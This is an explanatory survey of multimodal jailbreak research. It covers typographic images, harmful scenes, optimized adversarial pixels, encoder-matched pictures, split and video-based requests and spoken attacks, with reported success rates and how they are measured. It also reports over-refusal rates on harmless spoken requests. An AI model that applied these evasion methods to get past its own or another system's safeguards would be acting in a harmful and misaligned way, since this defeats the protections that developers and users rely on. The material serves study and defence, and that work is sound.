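# Multimodal jailbreaks: how images and audio get past text-based safeguards, and why tests use real media instead of text descriptions

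## What is a multimodal jailbreak?

A jailbreak is an input meant to make an AI model comply with a request that it should refuse under its safety rules. A multimodal jailbreak puts part or all of that request into an image or a recording. It targets a multimodal model, which takes images, sound or video as input as well as text. Vision-language models take images and text and answer in text. Audio-language models take speech or other sound directly, without a written transcript. Both are now common. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists dozens of open models that accept images, among them Google's Gemma-4-31B, and several that also accept sound, such as Nvidia's Nemotron3-Nano-Omni.

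Developers designed many of these models' safeguards for written requests. A text-based safeguard is any protection that works on words, such as refusal training on written requests or a filter that scans text. A request sent as an image or audio can get past some of these protections. How often this happens varies with the model and how the tester measures it.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

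NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack, in which the system's main user tries to get round restrictions on the model's output. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model will read while working for someone else, and the user is often the victim. Suppose a shopkeeper uses an AI assistant to sort scanned invoices, and a supplier has printed an instruction on one of them to mark it as paid. This is an injection, even though the instruction arrived in an image, because the shopkeeper asked for nothing forbidden.

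Writers often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, which the programmer Willison (2024) objected to in a blog post. NIST's vocabulary can add to the confusion because it also includes "direct prompt injection", in which the main user's text competes with the application developer's instructions. Asking who supplied the content and who wanted the forbidden result helps tell the two apart. The answer also determines whether an experiment has to measure if the model refuses its own user, as in a jailbreak, or if it follows instructions from a third party, as in an indirect injection.

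*Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) defines a jailbreak more formally, as an optimisation problem in which the attacker looks for the input that makes the answer as harmful as possible while keeping the input's visible toxicity below a threshold. If the toxicity score covers only words, the attacker can easily meet that condition by using a picture, because the typed part of the input may contain nothing to score.

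### One forbidden request, sent three ways

In this hypothetical example, an assistant's policy forbids it to explain how to fold a paper crane. One filter blocks any message containing the words "paper crane" before it reaches the model, and a second checks the model's answer before the user sees it. A user types a question asking how to fold a paper crane, then sends a picture of the printed question, then asks it aloud. To isolate the effect of how the question is sent, we assume for now that neither filter blocks the question or the answer.

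| Point in the system | Typed | Printed in a picture | Spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter on the input | The whole question, listed words included | Only text typed beside the picture, perhaps none | Only text typed beside the recording, perhaps none |
| Encoder | Nothing; a tokeniser splits the words into numbered pieces | The pixels | The sound wave, usually converted to a spectrogram |
| Language model | One vector per word piece | Often a few hundred vectors from the picture, plus any typed text | A series of vectors or audio tokens, often about 25 a second, plus any typed text |
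| Output filter | The written answer | The written answer | The written answer |

With the filters switched back on, the typed question never reaches the model. The picture and speech versions pass the first filter because they contain no typed words for it to match. An operator could recover the words by running text recognition on the picture or transcribing the speech, but this would take time and introduce some errors. Passing the word filter is also not enough for a successful jailbreak, because the language model may well read the printed question, recognise it as forbidden and decline to answer.

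The last row is the same for all three routes, so a filter that checks only the answer can catch folding instructions however the question arrived. A filter that judges the question and answer together is less reliable for the picture and the recording, because it may not receive the question. If the model replies in speech, a text filter also needs a transcript of the answer.

### How an image becomes vectors

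The encoder is the part of a model that turns pixels or sound waves into vectors, long lists of numbers that the language model can process. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the usual procedure for images. The system cuts the picture into small squares, called patches, puts the pixel values of each patch into a list, and multiplies that list by a learned matrix to get a vector. A transformer, the same type of network that underlies language models, then combines information across patches, so that each vector reflects the surrounding patches as well as its own.

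These vectors still have the wrong size and meaning for the language model. A projector, often just one more matrix, maps them into the same space as the model's word vectors. In the notation of *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), an encoder E turns the image I into visual tokens X = E(I), and a projector P turns those into Z = P(X). The language model receives Z along with the vectors for any typed text.

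Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, trained models on images of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 14 by 14. That makes 16 patches a side, or 256 visual tokens. For the later instruction tuning they doubled the resolution to 448 by 448, which gives 1,024 tokens, because reading text and charts needs fine detail. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 starts from an image of 896 by 896 pixels and gets 4,096 patches. It then averages neighbouring patches until 256 remain, and projects those. A picture of the paper-crane question therefore reaches Gemma 3 as 256 vectors, none of which is the vocabulary entry for "crane", even if the model reads the word without difficulty.

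### Two ways of handling sound

Speech has no ready-made units corresponding to letters or patches. The encoder first turns the waveform into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each pitch band at each moment. *OmniVinci* (2025) describes a system that records one frame of 128 bands every 10 milliseconds, so 30 seconds of sound yield 3,000 frames. Further layers condense these to 750 vectors, or 25 a second. A two-second question about paper cranes would become about 50 vectors.

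Models that use continuous features pass such vectors through an adapter, which does for sound what the projector does for images. Others use discrete audio tokens. The encoder compares each stretch of sound with a fixed codebook and replaces it with the number of the closest entry. *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features* (2025) points out that this is convenient because the codes can join the language model's vocabulary directly, with no adapter. But a filter that looks for the words "paper crane" won't find them in a string of numbers.

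Rounding to the nearest code loses information. The *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025) says the model began pre-training with discrete audio tokens as input but switched to continuous features in a later stage, because the tokens made it harder to capture fine acoustic detail. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a model that takes in a continuous stream and a stream of codes from a 6,561-entry codebook at the same time, each at 25 a second. Continuous features keep more of the speaker's accent and emotion, so a safety test can examine whether these change the model's behaviour. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) notes that if the representation drops them, the same test may mostly measure how well the system recognises speech.

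### Added encoders and joint training

Most vision-language models connect an already trained language model to a separately trained encoder through a lightweight projection layer, according to *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026). This is usually called late fusion. In early fusion, one network learns from text, images and perhaps sound from the start and represents them all in one shared space. An and colleagues add a category between the two for models that keep separate encoders but feed their output into a jointly trained network.

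Researchers apply these labels inconsistently. An and colleagues count Alibaba's Qwen3-VL as mid-fusion and therefore "native", while *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) gives it as an example of late fusion. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is also classified differently in the two works, as mid-fusion in one and early fusion in the other. It is safer to ask which parts a developer trained together, and when. Brown and colleagues varied these choices one at a time and found that an encoder trained from scratch alongside the language model did as well as a pretrained one when total compute was equal. Models with no encoder, which feed patches almost directly into the language model, did worse on questions about images.

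Joint training of this kind teaches a model to understand pictures, but the model learns to refuse mostly in a later stage. Even if a model has trained on images from the start, that later stage may include few forbidden images.

### Refusal training and the layers around it

As NIST outlines it, a model usually first learns to predict the next token from raw internet data. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers and use people's comparisons between answers to train a reward signal for further learning. Refusal training is part of this later work. Developers include forbidden requests in the examples and reward the model for declining them.

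Much of this training used text because the language model came first. According to *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), audio-language models typically extend a language model that has already had safety training, and they inherit its refusals only in part. Research also started with text. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) observes that most existing defences assume attacks come mainly through text and treat vision as a passive channel. NIST uses the term "mismatched generalization" for the resulting weakness, in which a model can understand an input that its safety training didn't cover.

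A system can stop a request at three layers: safeguards on the input, the model's own refusal, and filtering of the output (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026, *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*). A deployed product may have all three or only the model's refusal. Adding layers helps less than multiplying their individual failure rates would suggest, since, as NIST warns, detection systems may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor. A test result therefore applies to the particular arrangement tested, and a result for an open model with no filters may not hold for a commercial service that filters both input and output, even if both use the same language model.

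### What the rates measure

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a judge rates as answered. The judge can be a person, a list of phrases or, most often now, another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) stress in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because the rate counts goals reached, not attempts that worked.

A jailbreak's measured success rate depends heavily on how the answers are judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated forbidden requests into less widely used languages and scored the answers in several ways. Keyword matching, which counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, counted 144 successes in 150 cases. A language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing counted 4. Many answers from one of the three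 models had only translated the request back into English. Peng and colleagues had a judge model grade answers from 1 to 5 for danger and counted 4 and above as successes. They checked 180 verdicts by hand and found a false-positive rate of 1.7%.

Even a fairly good judge can make two equal success rates look different. If the true success rate is α, the expected reported rate is the judge's hit rate times α plus its false-alarm rate times (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with a true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge overcounts successes for one system and undercounts them for the other, so the reported rates are 60% and 46%. The same could happen with text and image requests to a single model, if its answers about images read differently and this changes the judge's errors.

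The refusal rate is the share of requests a model declines, and testers need to report it separately for harmful and harmless requests. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal. Feng and colleagues tested ten open audio-language models and found that, with no added defence, they refused an average of 17.1% of harmless spoken requests. The refusal gap is the difference between a model's refusal rate for requests given as text and its rate for the same requests given as images or speech. If a model declines 90 of 100 typed requests and 75 of the same 100 given as images, the gap is 15 percentage points.

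Refusal and success rates do not add up to 100%. Azulay and colleagues sort answers into refusal, misunderstanding, partial compliance and full compliance, and count only full compliance as a success. A model that describes the lettering in a picture without answering the question has neither refused nor complied. A lower refusal rate for pictures may therefore reflect misunderstanding as well as compliance.

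### How best-of-N raises a rate

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can fail on one try and succeed on another. Best-of-N means trying N versions of an input and counting a success if any of them works. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each of 100 forbidden requests has a 1% chance of getting an answer on any try, trying each once yields one success on average, an attack success rate of 1%. With 90 tries per request, the expected rate rises to about 60%, and with 392 it reaches 98%, even though each try is no more effective. The result also depends on how the chance of success varies between requests. If half the requests have a 2% chance and the other half have none, the single-try average is still 1%, but 90 tries per request give an expected rate of about 42%.

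Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, turned this into an attack by randomly varying the look or sound of a request between tries. On Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single plain typed request succeeded 0.6% of the time, and trying up to 10,000 varied versions raised the rate to 78%. With images, the rate reached 33% using up to 7,200 versions. Part of the increase came from the variation itself, not just the extra tries. In audio attacks on GPT-4o, 500 varied recordings succeeded about three times as often as 500 repeats of the same recording. Hughes and colleagues also fitted a power law to how the success rate grew with the number of tries and used it to forecast larger attacks. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law.

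Two attack success rates are comparable only if both attacks got the same number of tries. If each try has a 10% chance of success, five tries raise the success rate to 41%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and its rival 31%, but the first had 392 responses per request to choose from and the second had one. Azulay and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both versions five tries when they compared a visual cipher with a written one.

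## How can an image carry a request past safeguards built for text?

Jailbreaks that use images differ mainly in where the forbidden meaning is, and each kind gets past different safeguards. The meaning may be in lettering, in a scene, in the vectors that the encoder produces, or in a conclusion that the model has to draw for itself. In one well-known group of attacks, the attacker types the full request and uses the image only to make the model less likely to refuse.

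The table applies this to the imaginary policy against explaining how to fold a paper crane.

| Kind of image | What tells the model that the subject is a paper crane | Can a filter on the typed text catch it? | Can text recognition on the picture catch it? | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed words | Lettering in the picture | No | Often | Ordinary use of the model |
| Scene beside a mild question | A visible paper crane | No | No | Ordinary use of the model |
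| Optimised pixels | The typed question | Yes | No | The whole model |
| Picture matched to a concept | Vectors like those of a paper-crane photo | No | No | The encoder |
| Implied meaning | Clues in the picture | No | Rarely | Ordinary use of the model |

*MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark run on 17 recent models, uses a related distinction. It labels each case by how well the text and the image each conceal the harm. The best-known attacks date from 2023 and 2024, and researchers tried them on models that developers have since replaced, so their success rates show what worked at the time.

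### Words printed in the picture

A typographic image is an image of written text. When the request is in the image, the typed part of the message can be a harmless instruction to respond to whatever the image shows. Like the printed paper-crane question, such a request passes a filter on typed text but works only if the model reads the words and doesn't refuse.

*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) tested this on six open models with 500 forbidden questions. The average attack success rate was 44.8% for typed questions and 82.5% for the picture versions. People judged the answers, and a picture attack counted as a success if any of five tries worked.

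One model, CogVLM, accounts for part of that difference. It answered only 8.2% of the typed questions, but it seldom refused them. It handled messages without a picture poorly and often replied that the image did not contain the information. Without CogVLM, the two averages are 52.1% and 81.6%, and the difference falls from 38 points to 29.

Simply printing the question was not enough, either. Gong and colleagues also reworded each question as a piece of unfinished text for the model to complete. On a subset of 50 questions they tested the rewording and the picture separately, with these success rates:

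| How the question arrived | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed as a plain question | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| Printed as a plain question | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| Typed as text to complete | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Printed as text to complete | 92% | 90% | 82% |

Printing the plain question lowered the success rate on two of the three models. The high rates appeared only when the researchers combined the picture with the rewording, so the FigStep result doesn't measure what happens when someone photographs a question and sends it.

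To find out why the models failed to refuse, Gong and colleagues compared their internal vectors for harmless and forbidden questions. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, the vectors for typed questions formed two separate groups, while those for the printed versions overlapped. This is consistent with the idea that these models did not detect that a printed request was forbidden. In CogVLM, the groups overlapped even for typed questions, so the pattern does not explain every case.

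Text recognition could read the pictures about 89% of the time. But Llama 2, used as a judge, rated only 40% of the extracted texts harmful, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 30%. The filters failed mostly because they misjudged words that had been read correctly.

OpenAI had already added text recognition to GPT-4V, its first widely available model that accepted images, but FigStep still succeeded on 34% of questions, compared with 18% when the questions were typed. On the later GPT-4o, the rates were 48% and 28%.

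### A harmful scene beside a mild question

A picture that contains no text can also supply the subject of a request. A user might send a photograph of a paper crane and ask how to make the object in it. The typed question is harmless on its own, and text recognition finds no words. An image filter might recognise the crane, but people have many innocent reasons to send a picture of one. To identify the request, a safeguard has to consider the picture and the question together.

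Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *MM-SafetyBench*, tested how much a scene adds. They took 1,680 questions, removed the key phrase from each, and presented it in three kinds of picture: a computer-generated scene, the phrase in print, and both together. This gave 5,040 pairs of text and image, which they tested on 12 models. On the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, the original typed questions succeeded 41.0% of the time. The scene raised this to 45.4%, the printed phrase to 71.5%, and the two together to 72.1%, so nearly all of the increase came from the printed phrase.

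These averages combine two very different groups of questions. In five of the thirteen subject areas, including legal and financial advice, the model already answered 79% to 95% of the typed questions, so there were few refusals to get past. In the other eight areas, which include fraud and physical harm, it answered an average of 11% of questions when they were typed, 16% with a scene and 55% with print. The scene raised the average only slightly, and it lowered the rate in two of the eight areas.

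Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, tested the effect of adding a picture more cleanly. They typed out 750 harmful instructions in full and changed only what accompanied them.

| What accompanied the typed instruction | LLaVA-1.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.1% | 0.0% | 4.8% |
| A blank picture | 54.1% | 23.3% | 3.9% |
| A photograph of the harmful subject | 68.1% | 30.7% | 7.2% |

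Adding a blank image doubled the success rate of attacks on LLaVA, which suggests that the mere presence of an image weakened refusal in some models. The rate for GPT-4V hardly changed. A filter on typed text could have caught all of these instructions, because they were still typed out in the prompt.

Li and colleagues then built an attack called HADES, which moves the harmful keyword from the typed text into words printed in an image, adds a generated scene, and on open models also adds a strip of optimised pixels. Moving the keyword raised the success rate on Gemini Pro Vision from 34% to 51%, but lowered it on LLaVA-1.5 from 66% to 58%, partly because LLaVA misread some of the printed words. Adding the scene raised both rates by about 20 points, much more than in MM-SafetyBench. Here, though, the scene came with print, and Li and colleagues had revised it several times to make it look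 more harmful. The final rates were 90.3% on LLaVA-1.5, 71.6% on Gemini Pro Vision and 15.1% on GPT-4V.

Azulay and colleagues note that typographic attacks such as FigStep and those in MM-SafetyBench have been losing their effect on frontier models. Li and colleagues had expected such attacks to become more effective as models got better at reading. Frontier models now read far better, but a model that reads a request well is also more likely to recognise that it should refuse.

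### Pixels optimised by computer

In this kind of attack, a computer alters the pixels of a harmless picture, such as a photograph of a panda, until the model becomes more likely to give a certain kind of answer. In general form, the attacker has a picture x and looks for a change δ that

maximises Σ log p(yᵢ | x + δ), with no pixel value changing by more than ε.

Here the yᵢ are examples of the kind of answer the attacker wants, and p(yᵢ | x + δ) is the probability that the model produces yᵢ when given the altered picture x + δ. The limit ε keeps the change δ small.

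In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) optimised a picture to make a model more likely to produce a few dozen hateful sentences. They then showed it to MiniGPT-4 together with 40 typed harmful instructions. The picture made hateful answers more likely, but it also made harmful answers more likely on subjects that the sentences did not cover. The success rate for disinformation rose from 49% with an ordinary picture to as much as 91%, and for violence and crime from 50% to between 80% and 87%. Qi and colleagues compare this to prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a model to a new task by optimising its input without changing the model itself.

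The attack targets the model's refusal and leaves the request visible, so a filter that reads the typed instruction can still stop it. Running text recognition on the picture does not help, because the picture contains no words.

#### Why pixels are easier to optimise than words

The computer uses a gradient, which shows how steeply the log probability rises or falls as each pixel value changes. If each value j changes by a small amount δⱼ, the total effect is roughly Σ gⱼδⱼ, where gⱼ is the slope for that value. The best small change therefore moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the log probability, for a total gain of about ε Σ |gⱼ|.

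A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the average slope is 0.001 and each value moves by 0.01, the log probability rises by about 1.5. This makes the answer about 4.5 times as likely, even though each change alone has almost no effect. The approximation holds only for small changes, so the computer takes many small steps and recalculates the slopes after each one.

Text can't be changed in such small steps. There is no word a hundredth of the way from "crane" to "swan", so a program has to swap whole words and check the result. Slopes can suggest which swaps to try, but each swap is a large step and may not have the predicted effect.

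Qi and colleagues compared image and text attacks by optimising a string of text that took up as many of the model's input vectors as the picture did. The text attack needed about 12 times as much computation and still did worse on the same objective. For violence and crime, the text attack's success rate was 24%, lower than with no attack. By their count, the picture can take about 10^362,507 different forms, against 10^128 for the text. They add that there is no proof images will always be easier to attack, and that better methods of searching through text could narrow the difference.

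#### JaiLIP

Mia and Amini (2025), in *JaiLIP*, replace the fixed limit on each pixel with a penalty. Their program minimises

(average squared change in the pixels) + c × (loss on the harmful answers),

where the loss is low when the model is likely to give those answers. A larger c favours a stronger attack over a picture that stays close to the original. With the altered picture, the share of toxic outputs rose from 33.7% to 69.2% on BLIP-2 and from 28.0% to 66.4% on MiniGPT-4. An older method with a fixed limit reached 64.0% at best on BLIP-2, so most of the increase does not depend on the new objective.

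These figures are not directly comparable with the success rates of other jailbreaks. In the main test, the models continued passages whose openings tend to lead to toxic text, and software scored the continuations for insults, threats and similar language. The test did not measure whether a model had answered a forbidden request.

A viewer might well notice something wrong with the JaiLIP picture, although Mia and Amini call the changes imperceptible. In their own measurements, the picture scored 0.47 on a common measure of structural similarity, where 1 means that two pictures are identical. The older method scored 0.60 at its tightest limit.

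Florida International University's news site covered the work in June 2026. *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026) presents it as a risk for small businesses that use small, open or lightly protected models for tasks such as accounting and customer service. That is reasonable if a business runs a model like the two that Mia and Amini tested. Both models date from 2023, and the experiments do not cover any current commercial system.

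### Pictures matched to a concept in the encoder

An attacker can also optimise a picture without using the language model. Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in pieces*, start with a target, such as a photograph of a forbidden object, and run it through the encoder E to get its vector. They then alter a harmless-looking picture x to minimise the distance

‖E(x) − E(target)‖.

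When the distance is small enough, the language model receives almost the same input from both pictures. Under the paper-crane policy, x could look like a meadow to a person while its vectors resembled those of a picture of a paper crane. The user would then type a vague question about how to make the thing shown.

This gets past more safeguards than a plain photograph of the object. The typed question is harmless, the picture has no lettering, and a person checking it sees only a meadow. In principle, a filter using the same encoder as the model could still detect the crane, because it would receive the same misleading vectors.

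Shayegani and colleagues ran 6,400 queries on two open models, and three people judged the answers. On LLaVA, pictures matched to either a harmful image or an image of harmful words succeeded 85% of the time, and pictures matched to a combination of the two succeeded 87% of the time. On LLaMA-Adapter V2, the rates were 60% to 63%. The researchers attributed these lower rates to the model's poorer understanding of images, not to better safety.

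Shayegani and colleagues also tried matching a picture to the vector of a written phrase, taken from the text encoder paired with the image encoder. This worked less than 1% of the time. The two encoders are supposed to share one space, but image and text vectors occupy separate regions of it. The researchers suspect that a picture pushed into the text region no longer resembles anything the model has learned to interpret.

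*Con Instruction* (Geng, Tran and colleagues, 2025) shows how to encode a whole written instruction in a picture. The program starts from random noise and adjusts it until the picture's vectors, once the projector has mapped them into the language model's own space, closely match the model's vectors for the words. The resulting picture still looks like random noise, and the attacker need not type anything. The attacker needs the encoder, the projector and the language model's table of word vectors, but not the rest of the model.

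The larger LLaVA-1.5 answered 2.7% of a standard set of harmful requests when they were typed, and 74.2% when they were presented as optimised pictures with no text. The smaller version answered only 27.5% of the pictures, but it recognised the instruction in 43% of cases, compared with 92% for the larger one. The method also worked with sound on Qwen-Audio, an audio-language model, which answered 1.2% of the typed requests and 61.4% of the optimised recordings. On the larger LLaVA, FigStep did slightly better than the text-free pictures, at 76.6%, without access to the model's internals. Adding suitable text to the optimised pictures raised their rate to 81.3%.

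### Why success on small open models says little about large closed ones

Geng and colleagues sort attacks by the access they require. A white-box attack needs the whole model, because the computer has to calculate how each pixel affects the answer. The attacks by Qi and colleagues and by Mia and Amini are white-box. A grey-box attack, such as matching a picture to a concept, needs only some parts of the model. In a black-box attack, such as FigStep, the attacker only sends inputs and reads the answers.

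Anyone can download an open model and calculate its gradients. A closed model's weights are private, so an outsider who wants to use optimised pixels usually has to prepare the picture on an open model and hope it also works on the closed one. Matching a picture to a concept is easier if the closed system uses a publicly available encoder. If the encoder is also private, the attacker again has to prepare the picture on a different model and hope it transfers.

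Qi and colleagues tested three open models and found that a picture made to attack one could also increase toxic outputs from the others. A picture made for MiniGPT-4 raised that model's share of toxic outputs from 35% to 67%. On InstructBLIP, which uses the same language model, the share rose from 34% to 58%. On a version of LLaVA built on a different language model, Llama 2, it rose from 9% to 18%. These figures are the strongest results from several pictures.

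A much larger study, however, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), covers more than 40 models and reports great difficulty producing a picture that works broadly across them. Pictures transferred partly between models that started out identical and differed only in some additional training, but not between a model trained in one stage and a model trained in two. The study suggests that the optimisation may have too many degrees of freedom. If so, the freedom that makes pixels easy to optimise also lets the computer find a solution that depends on the details of one model. Optimised text is harder to produce but has transferred better. An earlier text attack worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard.

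Poor transfer of attacks from other models protects a closed model only while its weights stay private. An attacker who had the weights might still succeed.

### Meaning that the model has to infer

Azulay and colleagues leave the forbidden subject out of both the picture and the typed text. In one attack, they replace a harmful object in a scene with a harmless one and keep the surroundings as clues. For the paper-crane policy, the picture could show an origami class with a teapot where the finished crane should be. The user would ask how to make whatever the teapot replaced. Their other attacks change the words on a recognisable book cover or sign, use visual analogies, or write the request in symbols and supply a key.

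A filter on the typed text finds only placeholders, and an object detector finds only an ordinary object, such as a teapot. Text recognition usually finds harmless words or none. The key to the symbols contains the words of the request, but out of order and mixed with others. The model has to work out the subject before it can recognise the request as forbidden, and by then it is already solving the puzzle. But the answer is still in plain language, so a filter on the output can catch it.

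Azulay and colleagues tested these attacks on six recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacks need only ordinary access, but they require a capable model. In early trials, models often described the pictures literally or went off topic unless the researchers told them to work out the hidden meaning first.

#### Splitting a request into harmless parts

A request can also get through in pieces. To avoid the text recognition on GPT-4V, Gong and colleagues cut a picture of the key phrase into fragments that meant nothing on their own and sent them together. A filter that checks each picture separately finds only parts of words, but the model receives all the fragments and can join them. After the phrase was split, the success rate on GPT-4V rose from 34% to 70%, even with five tries per question instead of ten. On GPT-4o it rose from 48% to 62%.

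The parts can arrive in different turns of a conversation too. Shayegani and colleagues give examples in which a picture led a model to give a harmful answer, and the model then answered typed follow-up questions on the same subject. They did not measure how often this happens. A filter that checks only the latest message would miss the earlier picture that shows what the question is about.

#### Video

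Video gives an attacker many frames in which to place a request. In *Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video-Driven Prompting*, a paper for the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, Wang, He and colleagues turned typographic images in the style of FigStep into short videos, each repeating one image with no motion. On Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, the videos succeeded more often than the single images, although they contained no new information.

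Wang and colleagues think developers have done less safety training on video because suitable data are scarce and the training is difficult. They also compared the models' internal vectors for safe and unsafe inputs. The vectors for safe and unsafe videos were more similar than those for safe and unsafe images. The closer an unsafe input's vector was to those of safe inputs, the less likely the model was to begin a refusal. The correlations ranged from moderate to strong, but they do not prove that the similarity caused the failure to refuse.

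A video of identical frames still closely resembles a picture. When the researchers gave each frame a different wording of the request, the models were more likely to classify the input as a video, and its vectors moved closer to those of safe videos. Their full attack varies the frames this way and picks those that most resemble harmless material. They report that it also works on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, two closed models from 2025.

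## Is a spoken request refused less often than a typed one?

Spoken requests are often refused less than typed ones, but the difference is usually small, and in some models the typed version is more likely to get a harmful answer. The most direct evidence comes from JALMBench, for which Peng and colleagues collected 246 harmful requests from four existing test sets. They gave each request to 12 audio-language models, once as text and once as synthetic speech with the same words. The average attack success rate was 17.0% for text and 21.5% for speech.

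The test counted harmful answers, not refusals, so a model that misheard a request could score as well as one that declined it.

### Opposite results in different models

| Model | Typed | Spoken | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 9.6% | 58.9% | +49.3 |
| VITA-1.0 | 12.6% | 41.5% | +28.9 |
| Freeze-Omni | 9.8% | 13.0% | +3.2 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.8% | 3.3% | +2.5 |
| DiVA | 5.3% | 7.7% | +2.4 |
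| VITA-1.5 | 12.6% | 14.6% | +2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.1% | 5.7% | +1.6 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 18.7% | 19.5% | +0.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.9% | 7.3% | +0.4 |
| SALMONN | 38.2% | 38.6% | +0.4 |
| SpeechGPT | 29.8% | 20.7% | −9.1 |
| Spirit LM | 56.1% | 27.2% | −28.9 |

In eight of the 12 models, speech raised the share of requests answered by 3.2 percentage points or less. Each request accounts for 0.4 points, so Qwen2-Audio answered only one more request in speech than in text, and GPT-4o-Audio answered eight instead of two. Excluding LLaMA-Omni lowers the average difference from 4.5 points to 0.4.

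Peng and colleagues attribute the results for LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0 to a lack of safety training on audio. They compared LLaMA-Omni's internal vectors for harmless requests, harmful requests and harmful requests with persuasive wording. The vectors for typed requests formed separate groups, but those for spoken requests formed a single group, with no visible division between what the model should answer and what it should refuse. The model still understood speech well enough to give harmful answers to more than half the spoken requests.

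Later models can avoid this weakness. Typed requests succeed as often against VITA-1.5 as against VITA-1.0, but spoken requests succeed 14.6% of the time, down from 41.5%. The developers also switched to a different language model, so the comparison does not show which change helped.

### When poor understanding looks like safety

SpeechGPT and Spirit LM gave fewer harmful answers to speech than to text, but Peng and colleagues think this is because the models understand speech relatively poorly. A model that can't understand a spoken question about folding a paper crane won't explain how to fold one, whether or not its safety training allows it to. Improving the model's understanding of speech could therefore make it less safe, even if its safety training stayed the same.

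Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Now You Hear Me*, examined why spoken jailbreaks failed on another open model, Qwen2.5-Omni. Only 13.1% of the failures were refusals. In the rest, the model stopped too early, kept repeating the same sentences, or both. On one set of requests framed as fiction, typed versions succeeded 98.9% of the time and the best spoken versions 84.6%, but this difference is weak evidence of how willing the model is to refuse.

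Poor comprehension does not explain every result. *SpeechJBB* (2026) tests models with speech that switches between languages and uses spoken arithmetic problems to check comprehension separately. The open model Voxtral solved 72.9% of the problems and had the highest average jailbreak success rate, 48.3%. Gemini solved 97.9% and also sometimes gave harmful answers. Audio Flamingo solved only 6.3%, so its jailbreak success rate is much harder to interpret.

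The typed side of a comparison can be flawed too. Six of the 12 models in JALMBench needed audio with every message, so Peng and colleagues added a second of silence to each typed request sent to them. Li and colleagues had found that a blank picture doubled the success rate of typed requests on LLaVA, and silence might have a similar effect on some audio-language models. *RedVox* (2026) describes a design that can test for this by pairing each typed request with silence or one of two kinds of noise.

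### Discrete audio tokens and continuous features

Peng and colleagues argue that discrete audio tokens preserve refusals learned from text better than continuous features do. Their main example is GLM-4-Voice, which turns each 0.08 seconds of sound into one token and was trained on sequences mixing speech with text. Its internal vectors for typed and spoken requests overlapped, and attacks succeeded at almost the same rate in both forms. If spoken and written words enter the same sequence in a similar form, the model may learn to treat them alike.

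However, the evidence for this is thin. Peng and colleagues give GLM-4-Voice's spoken success rate as 19.5% in one set of results and 26.4% in others. The higher figure would be almost 8 points above the typed rate and would raise the 12-model average for speech from 21.5% to 22.1%, the average they give in some places.

In the other two models with discrete tokens, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, the success rates for typed and spoken requests differ widely. Among the models with continuous features, LLaMA-Omni and Qwen2-Audio both use the encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system. Speech raised the success rate by 49 points in LLaMA-Omni and by less than half a point in Qwen2-Audio, so the form of the audio input cannot explain the difference. Peng and colleagues suggest that training a model to align speech with text can close the gap between typed and spoken requests even with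 continuous features, though they still consider discrete tokens more promising.

### Accents, human voices and other languages

Accents made little difference on average in JALMBench. The success rate was 22.1% for both American and British English, 23.8% for Australian English and 24.5% for Indian English. The rates for some models varied much more. Spirit LM's rose from 27.2% with the American accent to about 40% with each of the other three, while SALMONN's fell from 38.6% with the American accent to 19.1% with the British one. GPT-4o-Audio's stayed between 3.3% and 3.7%.

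An accent can affect both how well a model recognizes the words in a request and how it responds. Removing unclear recordings helps separate these effects, but it also removes some of the speech that real users produce. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test of voice models in English and Chinese, discarded every synthetic clip in which transcription software got more than 5% of the words wrong. This removed 9.2% of the African English clips and 6.8% of the Indian English clips, but no more than 5.3% for any variety of Chinese.

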